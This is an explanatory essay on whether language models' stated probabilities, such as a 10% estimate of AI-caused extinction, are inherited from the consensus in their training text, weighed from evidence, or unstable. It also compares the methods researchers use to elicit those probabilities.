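# Do language models inherit the consensus probabilities of their training text?

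## What it would mean for a model to inherit a probability

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. People ask it for facts, but also about open questions, such as whether a ceasefire will hold, whether a disputed finding is true, or how likely some disaster is. The model will usually give a number. Anyone who takes that number as advice has reason to care whether it reflects the prevailing opinion in the text the model learned from, the evidence in that text, or merely the wording of the question.

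Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models without web access how likely it is that advances in AI will end in "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 people answered it with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The researchers disagreed far more than the models, with the middle 90% of their answers running from 0% to 70%, and the models' answers cluster around a figure that is neither the researchers' median nor their mean. Kauk considers it unlikely that the models reached this figure by independent judgment and suspects that it came from their training data, including published expert polls. That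 may well be right, but a tally of answers cannot establish it, and it helps to define the claim before testing it.

### How a number gets into a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers make a model. They first collect a corpus, the text the model will learn from. In pretraining, the model predicts how each text in the corpus continues, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections when the prediction is wrong. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that pass a check for correctness.

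Current models train on a very large and varied corpus. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists web pages, software code, reference sites, physical texts and chats from users who allow it, for a total of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It also lists text written by other language models, so an opinion can reach a new model through an older model's answers.

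A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training corpus contains little or no text. This date is imprecise. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's *Models overview* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data, but January 2025 as the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable.

Pretraining teaches a model to match text, which may not reflect the world accurately. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, illustrate the difference with a biased coin that lands heads more than half the time. A model that has learned only how people write will finish a sentence about the toss with "heads" as often as writers do, and writers mention heads far more often than tails. The coin's actual chance of heads may be quite different. If the user wants a single best guess, the model should instead say heads every time, because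 that is correct most often. Wagner and Abend also cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the colour.

Post-training can change what a model's internal states are for. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that after pretraining alone, their only function is to help predict text. A true picture of the world is useful for that, but a false and simpler picture would also serve if it predicted the text equally well. Once human raters reward truthful answers, the paper argues, truth becomes part of the states' function, and it makes sense to speak of belief. Credence is the philosophical term for strength of belief. A model's credence in a statement is the probability that the model gives it, or acts as if it gives it, and using the term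 doesn't assume that the model is conscious. Researchers measure credence in several ways. Kauk's 10% is a stated probability, a number that the models wrote out when asked.

### Whose consensus

People often say that language models repeat the consensus. In *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 post on Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather calls them "consensus machines", but by consensus he means whatever reply the data and later training make most likely for a given prompt, not a vote of experts. The word can refer to at least five different quantities, and their values differ on the extinction question.

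The crudest measure of consensus is the number of texts that assert a claim. Most texts that say AI will or will not destroy humanity give no probability, and a news story that fifty sites reprint counts fifty times. The green bananas illustrate the same problem, because the number of sentences depends on what people find worth writing down.

The press also publishes probabilities. In September 2026, after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had drawn over 110 million views, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really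 badly", which is vaguer than extinction. A reader of the press would get a figure between 10% and 25%, no doubt partly because people who think the risk is negligible have less reason to publish a figure.

The consensus in news coverage can differ from the numbers quoted in it. Axios reported that people largely saw Hubinger's post as a public-relations blunder or as fear marketing before a share sale. A corpus could contain his figure a thousand times, mostly in articles whose writers did not believe it.

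Expert consensus depends on which experts one asks, and how. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the survey Kauk took his question from, gives a median of 5% for that wording. A nearly identical question, about human inability to control future AI systems, got a median of 10%. Both medians were the same in the 2022 survey. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked about human extinction by 2100 from any cause. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median answer was 6% among specialists in the relevant fields and 1% among "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions.

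Reporting also changes how expert opinion comes across. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a campaign page, cites the 2022 survey as finding that 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The median could still be below 10%. But readers remember the 10%, and a language model may also learn to put that number after "AI researchers" and "extinction".

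A market price is the probability implied by trading on a prediction market. Human extinction can hardly have a meaningful market price, because nobody would be left to collect on the bet. The nearest equivalent is a crowd forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading. A question there on extinction before 2100, opened by the user jzima (2017), shows 1%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a Metaculus figure of 5% for a wording that includes near-extinction, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Markets work better for questions that settle soon, such as whether the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic gauge of global danger, will stand at 60 seconds to midnight or less by a given month. Market prices are also convenient for research because each has an exact date.

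The models' 10% therefore matches the low end of the printed figures and one wording of the expert survey, but it is double the experts' median on the question Kauk asked.

### Inheritance and its neighbours

A model has inherited a probability when it assigns that probability because it was the consensus in its training corpus. If developers retrained the model on a corpus with the same measurements, events and documents, but with the prevailing opinion about them shifted from 20% to 50%, an inherited credence would move with the opinion. A credence that didn't move would rest on something else, and one that moved part of the way would be partly inherited.

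This definition resembles one used in research on memorization. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) counts a training example as memorized if models that saw it predict it much better than models that did not. To measure this, the researchers trained a set of models on random subsets of the data and compared, for each example, the models trained with it and the models trained without it. Inheritance is harder to test because opinion and evidence appear in the same documents, often in the same sentence, so leaving out a document can remove both. A competent expert's opinion is also itself evidence. The definition therefore works only if "evidence" means the first-hand material (trial results, vote counts, the record of past cases) and only the opinions about that material vary.

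A model can agree with the consensus probability in its training text without inheriting it. For example, a model and a panel of epidemiologists may both assign an outcome a probability of 5% because both used the same trial results. If the epidemiologists had misread the trials and said 30%, a model that based its estimate on the results would still assign 5%.

Reasoned deference is harder to distinguish from inheritance, because a model that defers to experts also changes its probability when they change theirs. But if the corpus contained good evidence that the experts had a poor record on such questions, or that most of them had copied a single early estimate, a model that defers for a reason would move away from their number, unlike one that had merely absorbed it. Deference also tends to show in what the model writes, because the model can state its reason ("specialists have a good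 record here").

Copying a number from the prompt also differs from inheritance, because the number comes from the user or a search result and may never have been in the corpus. *Foresight Arena* (2026) quotes results from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The best model had a mean squared error of 0.136 on its own and 0.122 with the crowd forecast in its prompt, compared with 0.121 for the general public. Copying the crowd forecast would bring the model's error close to the public's in this way, but two similar averages are not proof that the model copied. A study of inheritance therefore has to keep such numbers out of the prompt, as Kauk did.

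Inheritance is silent when the model presents the number as its own judgment without naming the consensus as its source. Kauk asked each model for a brief explanation and found that only 18% of the explanations contained words such as "survey", "expert", "researcher" or "forecaster". If the 10% is inherited, most models passed it on silently. The search was crude, because an explanation may mention experts even if the model did not rely on them, and Kauk did not analyse the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. Silence is also not a sign of inheritance by itself, since a model that had weighed the evidence would have no need to mention a survey either. But when inheritance is silent, users lose the chance to discount the number. Someone who has read the survey and then gets 10% from a model may mistake the repeated estimate for a second opinion.

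### A weight between consensus and evidence

A small formula makes the degrees of inheritance easier to see. It is an illustration only and does not describe what happens inside a network. Let m be the model's probability, c the consensus (of a group that one has named beforehand) and e the probability that the evidence supports. Then

logit m = w logit c + (1 − w) logit e, where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)).

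The logit, or log-odds, stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a step from 1% to 2% counts for much more than a step from 50% to 51%. Averaging on this scale is an established way to pool forecasts. Douven (2026) used it with equal weights in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, as one of several methods for combining the answers of 15 models. The weight w in the formula measures how closely the model follows the consensus, from 0 if it uses only the evidence to 1 if it repeats the consensus.

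Suppose the media's consensus on some question is 20%, the evidence supports 60%, and the model says 25%. The three logits are −1.386 for c, 0.405 for e and −1.099 for m. Solving for w gives

w = (logit m − logit e)/(logit c − logit e) = (−1.099 − 0.405)/(−1.386 − 0.405) ≈ 0.84.

If that weight is a real property of the model, it also predicts what the model would have output under a different consensus. With a media consensus of 50% and the same evidence, the model would have output about 52%. A model with w = 0 would have output 60% under either consensus.

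The value of w depends heavily on the choice of c. In the extinction question, m is 10%. If c is 10%, the lower of the printed figures, w is exactly 1 for any e other than 10%. If c is 5%, the researchers' median, and the evidence supports 20%, w is about 0.52. The formula has no term for the wording of the question or for habits instilled by post-training. A model that fully adopted a 20% consensus and then moved its answer slightly towards 50% would also give 25%, and in the formula the difference would appear as the effect of evidence.

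A worse difficulty is that consensus and evidence usually agree. When c equals e, the numerator and denominator are both zero for a model that gives the common answer, so every value of w fits equally well. Hausfather observes that even Grok, whose developer has tried to steer it away from mainstream views, gives scientifically accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution. The expert consensus on these subjects follows the evidence, so a model that repeats the experts and a model that has weighed the studies will give the same answers, however many questions we ask about them.

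The weight w is hardly more informative when c and e nearly agree. With c at 20% and e at 22%, an answer of 21% gives w ≈ 0.49, but an answer of 25% gives w ≈ −1.4, which makes no sense as a weight. Models' answers vary by that much when the same question is repeated. In Kauk's data, only about half of the variation among single answers reflected stable differences between models and their settings. The rest was noise from run to run, which is why he averaged five runs. The informative questions are those where consensus and evidence are far apart, but people still disagree about the value of e for most of them.

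### Standing in for the evidence

Since e is rarely known, researchers use substitutes, such as a market price from a known date. Douven compared models with the prediction-market price at each model's training cutoff. That price reflects how traders judged the information available by then, much of which could also have been in the corpus. But a market price is also a consensus. It can stand in for e when the question is whether a model follows the media, but if the question is whether the model follows the market, the price is c and e is still unknown.

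Another approach leaves e unknown and changes the training text, which comes closest to the definition of inheritance. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), further training on people's reactions shifted six models' answers by about 14 to 23 points, so text that expresses an attitude can move a model. But further training on chosen sentences is very different from spreading a different consensus through trillions of tokens, and the result is little guide to the size of the effect in an ordinary corpus. This may be the only approach available for the extinction question, which has neither a market price nor a usable outcome. Kauk suggests testing whether the models' estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training.

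The most common substitute is the eventual outcome. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the wording of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compared the models' probabilities with the outcomes. It used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, forecasts of 55% and 95% both mean the event is more likely than not. If it happens, they score (0.55 − 1)² ≈ 0.20 and (0.95 − 1)² ≈ 0.003. If it does not, they score about 0.30 and 0.90, so the more confident forecast gets a much larger penalty for being wrong.

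Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A model that assigns 30% to ten events, three of which occur, is perfectly calibrated on them. That may mean very little, since anyone who knows that three in ten such events occur can give 30% every time without reading the questions. This earns a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives 60% to five of the events, including the three that occur, and 0% to the other five is just as well calibrated but scores 0.12. The Brier score rewards both calibration and this ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones, so Li and colleagues compared every model with a constant forecast at the base rate, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

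Neither measure detects inheritance by itself, because a model that had absorbed the prices of a well-calibrated market would be well calibrated too. Outcomes help only over many questions where the consensus differs from what the evidence supports. On questions like the worked example, where the consensus is 20% and the evidence rightly supports 60%, the consensus would score 0.40 on average, the model's 25% would score 0.36, and a forecast of 60% would score 0.24. The order can easily reverse on a single question. In the 40% of cases where the event does not happen, the model's 25% scores 0.06 and the better-founded 60% scores 0.36.

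## Three explanations of why models agree with the consensus

A model's probability can end up near the consensus in at least three ways. The model may repeat the most common opinion in its corpus (echo). It may draw on the evidence in the corpus, including the fact that informed people agree (evidence). Or it may have no settled credence and instead produce a number when asked, shaped by the prompt and its post-training. Only echo is inheritance in the full sense. The same model might echo on one question and weigh evidence on another.

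### Echo

One explanation is that models echo their training text. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the frequencies in its corpus, where the most common answer to a contested question is usually the prevailing view. Post-training then rewards the model for giving one safe answer where it could have given several, without anyone reassessing the question. When a user asks for a probability, the model gives the number that usually accompanies that view.

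Hausfather accepts most of this in his Skeptical Science post. In his account, pretraining gives common, consistent answers a high probability and new or rare ones a low probability, and post-training pushes the model further towards the mainstream. Kauk's suspicion about the 10% estimate of extinction is the same idea applied to a single number.

However, pretraining may do more than match frequencies. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million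 parameters (adjustable internal values) scored 59.0%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution.

That counts against pure echo, but only for errors without a pattern. When the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, about what frequency matching would give. A mistaken consensus is more like the false rule than like random errors, because people who share a wrong theory make the same mistakes. The truth did have some advantage over one false rule of a different design, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. Arithmetic in such small models also differs greatly from a dispute about epidemiology. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect pretraining alone to filter out a consistent error.

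Frequency matching also predicts too much variety in models' answers. Wagner and Abend give the example of whether the Earth is flat. A model that faithfully imitated the American adults in one survey would answer "round" about 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. Commercial assistants do not say the Earth is flat 10% of the time. The echo explanation therefore works only if post-training turns a majority among texts into a nearly uniform answer.

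The mathematics of post-training shows how this could happen. A common method maximises the reward for an answer, minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. The best possible result is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(β r(y)),

where p₀(y) is the pretrained model's probability for answer y, r(y) is the reward, and β is a setting that grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose the pretrained model gives the majority view 60% and the minority view 40%, and raters like the majority view slightly better, by 0.1 on the reward scale. With β = 10, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e ≈ 4.1, so the majority view gets about 80%. With β = 50, it gets 99.6%.

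Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that a slight majority among annotators can create such a gap in reward. They also used questions about everyday decisions to train models to favour one side of a cultural difference in values, such as that between individualism and collectivism. With the simplest training method, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. This happened even on topics left out of the training and in models that had initially leaned the other way. But the training was deliberately one-sided and concerned values, so the result shows that post-training can impose a uniform answer, not that it does so on disputed facts.

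Raters could easily favour the consensus without meaning to. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that raters tend to prefer replies that are already more probable under pretrained models, even when the replies are equally correct. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human feedback may connect a model only to what the raters believe, rather than to the truth. In a technical dispute, most raters presumably know the prevailing view but have not read the studies.

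*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that this narrowing loses little. The paper compares pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 2, now an old model, on 434 short questions about controversial topics. The pretrained version usually answered "yes" or "no", and its answer often changed from one sample to the next. The post-trained version usually gave a longer reply that presented both sides, and what it left out was mostly unhelpful. On this account, post-training combines the different views in one reply instead of picking the majority view.

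A single number can't present both sides, though. A model that must give one has to weigh the views or fall back on a habit, and a habit of even-handedness would push the number towards 50%, whatever the consensus. When models must choose one answer, their answers can lose much of their variety. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general post-training removed half the spread of models' simulated survey answers with very little gain in accuracy. On one question, a model predicted "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although the mean answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a ten-point scale. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that further training on example answers can also leave a model's answers more varied than the target.

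The step from predicting text to stating a probability is the hardest to defend. Wagner and Abend's biased coin illustrated that matching text, giving the best answer and estimating a chance are different tasks. Suppose 80% of the texts on a drug assert that it works. That figure does not determine what probability the model should give when a user asks for one, because the writers of those texts may be almost certain that the drug works or may think it only slightly more likely than not.

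Echo can explain a stated probability only if the model also learned the numbers, or at least the degree of confidence, that writers attach to a view. This is plausible for extinction, because newspapers and surveys have published figures such as 10% many times. It is less plausible for an ordinary forecasting question on which nobody has published a number, because the model then has to turn words such as "unlikely" into a figure, and echo alone doesn't determine which figure.

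### Evidence

According to the evidence explanation, models agree with the consensus because the evidence in their training text supports it, not because they copied it. That text contains trial reports, vote counts and price histories as well as commentary. Experts drew their conclusions from much the same material, so a model that used it well would usually reach similar ones. Where the first-hand material is missing or too hard to judge, the experts' agreement is itself a reason to believe them. A model that has learned from many people may also combine knowledge that none of them had in full.

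A model may not use the evidence in its training corpus. Pretraining rewards whatever predicts the text, and a popular error helps to predict the texts that repeat it. The best reply is that the corpus also includes first-hand reports, and a model will predict thousands of laboratory results better with a roughly correct picture of the chemistry than with a slogan about it. How much this helps depends on the subject, because commentary can outnumber first-hand reports many times over. A model could also learn both views, and reproduce the popular one in some contexts and the correct one in others.

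### When it is rational to defer to a consensus

A person without data of their own has good reason to stay near informed opinion. How near depends on how that opinion formed. Suppose 100 people judge a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Sixty say yes and forty say no. Starting from even odds, each yes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each no divides them by 1.5. Yes has 20 more votes than no, so the odds in favour of yes are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1.

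Now suppose that only five of the 100 looked into the question. Three of them said yes and two said no, and 19 others copied each of the five. The count is still 60 to 40, but the odds are only 1.5 to 1, so the probability of yes is 60% rather than near-certainty.

Wagner and Abend make the general point that when judges err independently and a majority favours one answer, the probability that the answer is correct is higher than the share of judges who favour it. They add that this "wisdom of the crowd" works in some fields but not in others. A rational adviser who defers to a consensus may therefore be more confident than the people in it, as long as those people are right more often than chance and reached their views independently. A language model would have difficulty checking for independence, because its training text often doesn't show which documents copied from others.

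Deference also makes less sense for anyone with better evidence than the experts have. A model's corpus may include the studies the experts read, but their opinion already reflects those studies, so counting them again would be a mistake. A careful reasoner would depart from the experts' estimate only for a specific reason, such as a later trial or a flaw in a source they all relied on.

Agreement with the consensus can still count against the evidence explanation, even if that explanation includes rational deference. A model that defers rationally gives less weight to a consensus that spread by copying, whereas a model that echoes its training text follows the consensus in proportion to the amount of text that repeats it.

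Hausfather's case for welcoming "consensus machines" also depends on how a consensus arose, although his Skeptical Science post doesn't discuss this. He argues that search engines return popular results and let readers choose the one that suits them, whereas a model gives a single best answer, which on scientific questions is usually the experts'. Wide use of models could therefore restore the public's shared picture of the facts. His examples include climate change and vaccines, where separate lines of research converge. The argument is much weaker for a consensus that grew out of a few widely quoted guesses. He also worries that developers will build models to suit particular political camps, which would give each camp its own consensus.

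Dierking and colleagues see a drawback to one-sided training even when the default answer is reasonable. As they increased this training, their models became worse at presenting the opposing view when a prompt explicitly asked for it. In most cases, the models had also become unable to recognise which answer expressed that view. If something similar happens with disputed facts, users who distrust the consensus answer may not get a fair statement of the alternative even if they ask for one.

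### How a model can surpass its sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that learns by imitation can outperform everyone it imitates. Plain imitation cannot. If k experts supply equal parts of the data on every question, a perfect imitator answers each time like an expert picked at random. Its expected score R is the average of theirs, and an average is never higher than the best score in it:

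R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k ≤ the highest of R₁, …, Rₖ.

The result changes with the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely continuations. At a very low temperature, it almost always picks the most likely one. Suppose a chess player finds the best of 20 possible moves half the time and otherwise picks one of the 20 at random. A model that imitates this player at normal temperature plays the best move 52.5% of the time, as the player does. At very low temperature, it plays the best move almost every time, because the player's errors are spread over the 19 other moves and each is much less common than the best move. When a model imitates several experts, low temperature works like a majority vote.

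To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained models on human games from the chess site Lichess, leaving out games by players above a chosen rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached about 1500 at very low temperature. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Its training games were less varied, which probably left fewer scattered errors for a vote to cancel. They stress that their models only removed errors, and that the experiment offers no evidence that models can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

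In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this route denoising and add two more, selection and generalisation. They invented facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about them, and trained models on what the experts wrote. Denoising worked well when the experts' errors were independent. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

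Voting can fail when many people share a misconception. A model can then still surpass its sources by selection, if people write mostly about what they know. For two sources a and b, the condition is that

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is how well a source answers a question, g is the probability that a text on that question comes from that source, and E is the average over questions. In words, the source that writes more about a question must tend to be the better one on it. When this held strongly, the models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

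Generalisation, which means combining facts from different sources, was much harder. For example, one expert might know which town a writer was born in and another which country that town is in, so neither alone could name the writer's country of birth. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that relied on which names occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right.

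These results support the evidence explanation less than they seem to. Denoising returns the most common answer, so it can make a model more accurate than any one of its sources but cannot correct an error that most of them share. Selection depends on specialists writing more than other people, so it can favor a view that most people reject only if most of the texts express that view. A defender of echo could accept both results and add that echo is often accurate. Selection may also fail on public controversies, which attract many writers who know little about the subject.

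Generalisation is different because it can lead to a conclusion that no source has stated or that most sources contradict, so it matters most when the consensus is wrong. Writing out the steps helped, which gives some reason to expect more generalisation from current models, since they often reason at length before they answer. But Abreu and colleagues scored answers as right or wrong, and the experts in their experiment made no errors, so their results don't establish how confident a model should be when its sources disagree.

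### No settled credence

Echo and evidence both assume that the model has a credence and that a question can reveal it. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that models have credences but doubt that researchers have established either assumption. Researchers can, for instance, ask a model many times whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and treat the share of "yes" answers as its credence. But that share depends on the temperature, a setting the user chooses, which can hardly be part of what the model believes. Keeling and Street allow that using the temperature from training could avoid this distortion, but they see no known mechanism that would make the resulting frequencies follow a credence.

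The claim that there is nothing stable to inherit goes further, because it requires a model's estimate to change when neither the question nor the evidence has changed in substance. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) offers support from nine open-weight models given the same evidence in several forms, such as a record of outcomes or a stated rate. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a record of outcomes changed how the model continued the record but hardly changed its estimate, while a stated rate did change the estimate. The largest models used the evidence no better than the smallest.

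Post-training may add to the instability. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models can describe how answers should be distributed but fail to reproduce that distribution when they answer one call at a time. A model might put the chance of an event at 70% yet predict the event in every run. Measuring its credence by repeated sampling would give 100%, while asking it for a number would give 70%. On the view that models have no settled credence, neither figure is more genuine. Wagner and Abend would not find the gap troubling, because a best guess and a probability answer different questions.

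*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best evidence for a settled credence. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They asked for 16 outputs per case, including a probability, a plain decision and several bets. They then tested whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the outputs, could predict the rest.

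In the most capable models, the hidden number ranked the outputs correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. In the best of them, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. Weaker models were less consistent, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

Even so, a capable model may not have one fixed probability for each question. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the stated probability came from differences in the reasoning the model happened to write. Their prompts also supplied the relevant facts, so the consistency may not carry over to questions that a model must answer from its training text. Consistency also doesn't show where a probability came from. A model that had absorbed the figure of 10%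 from newspapers, and then bet in line with it, would pass all of these tests.

The 241 models in Kauk's survey clustered closely around 10%, which would be surprising if the prompt alone determined their answers. But every model got the same prompt and went through similar post-training, which could explain the cluster. Settling this would require changing the prompt's wording and seeing whether the cluster moves.

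### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ on five points, one of which is wording. The predictions below are tendencies, and each depends on further assumptions about the corpus. The predictions of echo and rational deference differ most clearly when the amount of text changes but the information in it stays the same.

| What changes or differs | Echo | Evidence | No settled credence |
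|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | The number stays put unless the new wording calls up a different published figure or body of opinion | Equivalent wordings get nearly the same number | The number shifts with format, framing and examples, even when the meaning stays the same |
| The training text | Repeating an opinion moves the number, even if the copies add no information | New first-hand data and independent judgments move it; mere copies do not | New text changes answers to similar prompts, with little effect on other ways of asking |
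| The date, before or after the knowledge cutoff | The number matches the prevailing opinion up to the cutoff and misses later shifts | The number matches what the evidence supported by the cutoff, with more uncertainty about later events | No date's consensus fits the answers consistently better than another's |
| The market price disagrees with the press | The number is nearer to the press, unless the corpus often quoted the price | The number is nearer to the price at the cutoff, if traders used evidence that is also in the corpus | The distance from the price depends on the prompt |
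| The consensus disagrees with the evidence | The number stays with the consensus and shares its errors | The number moves towards the evidence, most of all where the consensus has a visible flaw | The side the model takes depends on how the user asks |

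## How a model's probability is elicited

Any test of the three explanations needs a probability from the model, and that probability can depend on how researchers get it. They mainly use four methods: asking the model to state a probability, reading the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, counting its answers over many runs, and inferring a probability from its choices. To show how the methods differ, the examples below use invented figures for one question, whether a ceasefire will hold until the end of the year.

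### One question, four methods

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used two prompts. One asked only for a number between 0 and 1. The other asked for detailed reasoning and then a number, and a further call to a model put the answer into the required format, because the researchers worried that a strict format would impair the reasoning. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) put each question in a fresh conversation that mentioned no decision or payoff, asked it five times and averaged the answers. If a model's five answers about the ceasefire are 65%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 75%, its stated probability is 70%.

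Asking a model for a probability works even when its developer exposes only the text it generates. But the number it gives is also text, and the model may have learned which figures people tend to write after such a question. Wagner and Abend add that the probabilities a model writes for competing outcomes need not add up to 100%.

The next method uses the probabilities that a model computes for every possible next word before it writes one. Hofweber and colleagues turn these into a credence. They start from the question "Is it the case that p?", where p is the statement, and from the probability that the reply is "yes". That figure alone would be too low, because a model can also agree with "sure" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all such replies to get as(p), the probability of assent. Adding up "no", "never" and the like gives ds(p), the probability of dissent. The credence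 is assent as a share of the two:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose researchers ask the model whether a ceasefire will hold, and it gives 45% probability to replies that assent, 5% to replies that dissent and 50% to replies that avoid the question, such as a remark that nobody can predict a war. Its credence that the ceasefire will hold is then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. Researchers can simplify the calculation by counting only "yes" and "no", but the accuracy of this approximation depends on the model.

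The definition has to leave out evasive replies, but the credence may then rest on a small share of the replies. A model that evades 99% of the time, assents 0.9% and dissents 0.1% still gets a credence of 90%. Hofweber and colleagues also exclude phrases such as "I am quite sure that", because the strength of such a phrase ought to match the credence and so should not help to define it. Their definition covers only what the replies reveal, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie. It also doesn't guarantee that the credences in a statement and its negation add up to 100%, which they regard as a demand of rationality that a model may or may not meet.

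A more serious difficulty is that "yes" may be only the model's best guess, which Wagner and Abend distinguish from a probability. The ratio might still rank statements in the right order, but its size is not necessarily the model's credence.

Counting answers has the same weakness. If the model answers immediately and the temperature is 1, the count estimates the ratio above, so about 18 of 20 yes-or-no answers would be "yes". A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, or about 99%. This illustrates why Keeling and Street objected to inferring a credence from such counts. If the model reasons before it answers, the count measures how often its reasoning ends in "yes".

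Researchers can infer a model's probability from the bets it accepts, without asking it to write one. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* offers the model contracts that cost 100 and pay 100/p\* if an event happens, where p\* is a threshold the researchers choose. Anyone who cares only about average winnings should buy when their credence is above p\*. If the model buys ceasefire contracts that pay 200 (a threshold of 50%) and 167 (60%) but declines one that pays 143 (70%), its credence lies between 60% and 70%, say 65%.

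This inference assumes that the model treats the winnings as worth having and has no aversion to risk or gambling. Smolin and Wilder relax the assumption by estimating each threshold from the model's choices. If z is the hidden credence, they fit

logit Pr(act) = α + β logit z,

so the model acts half the time when logit z = −α/β. A model that bets only above 75% where 67% would be enough then counts as cautious about bets, not as less confident in the event. But Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to fix the scale of z. Their method can therefore test whether choices and stated numbers rise and fall together, but it can't provide an independent check on whether the stated numbers are too high.

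The imaginary model's probability is now 70% when it is asked, 90% by its next-word probabilities, 90% or 99% by counting, and 65% by its bets. Suppose the press consensus is 90% and the evidence supports 60%. In the earlier formula, the weight w on the consensus is then about 0.25 for the stated number, 1 for the next-word credence and 0.12 for the bets. Depending on the method, the same model would seem to rely mostly on evidence or to have inherited its credence entirely. Methods that favour the likelier answer can therefore make a model look as if it inherited the consensus whenever the consensus is more confident than the evidence warrants.

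### Whether the methods agree in practice

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of testing the same knowledge. In one, models answered multiple-choice questions, such as how likely two dice are to add up to 7. In the other, models continued a text about the throw, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible next words with the true chances of each total. The models did well on the explicit questions, but the probabilities of their continuations often differed from the true chances. Irrelevant events, such as earlier independent results, also shifted these probabilities.

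One of their examples gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff inside and outside surgical wards. Asked for the probability that a worker named Sam has anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B gave the correct answer, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. In an open-ended reply based on the same figures, the model singled out anxiety because of its 13% rate in surgical wards. Later in that reply, it calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety. The model could do the calculation, but it had committed to an answer first.

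Such gaps are a reason not to substitute text continuations for stated probabilities, though they don't prove that a model has two conflicting credences. A continuation follows patterns in the training text more directly, so it would presumably make a model seem more dependent on prevailing opinion than its considered answer is.

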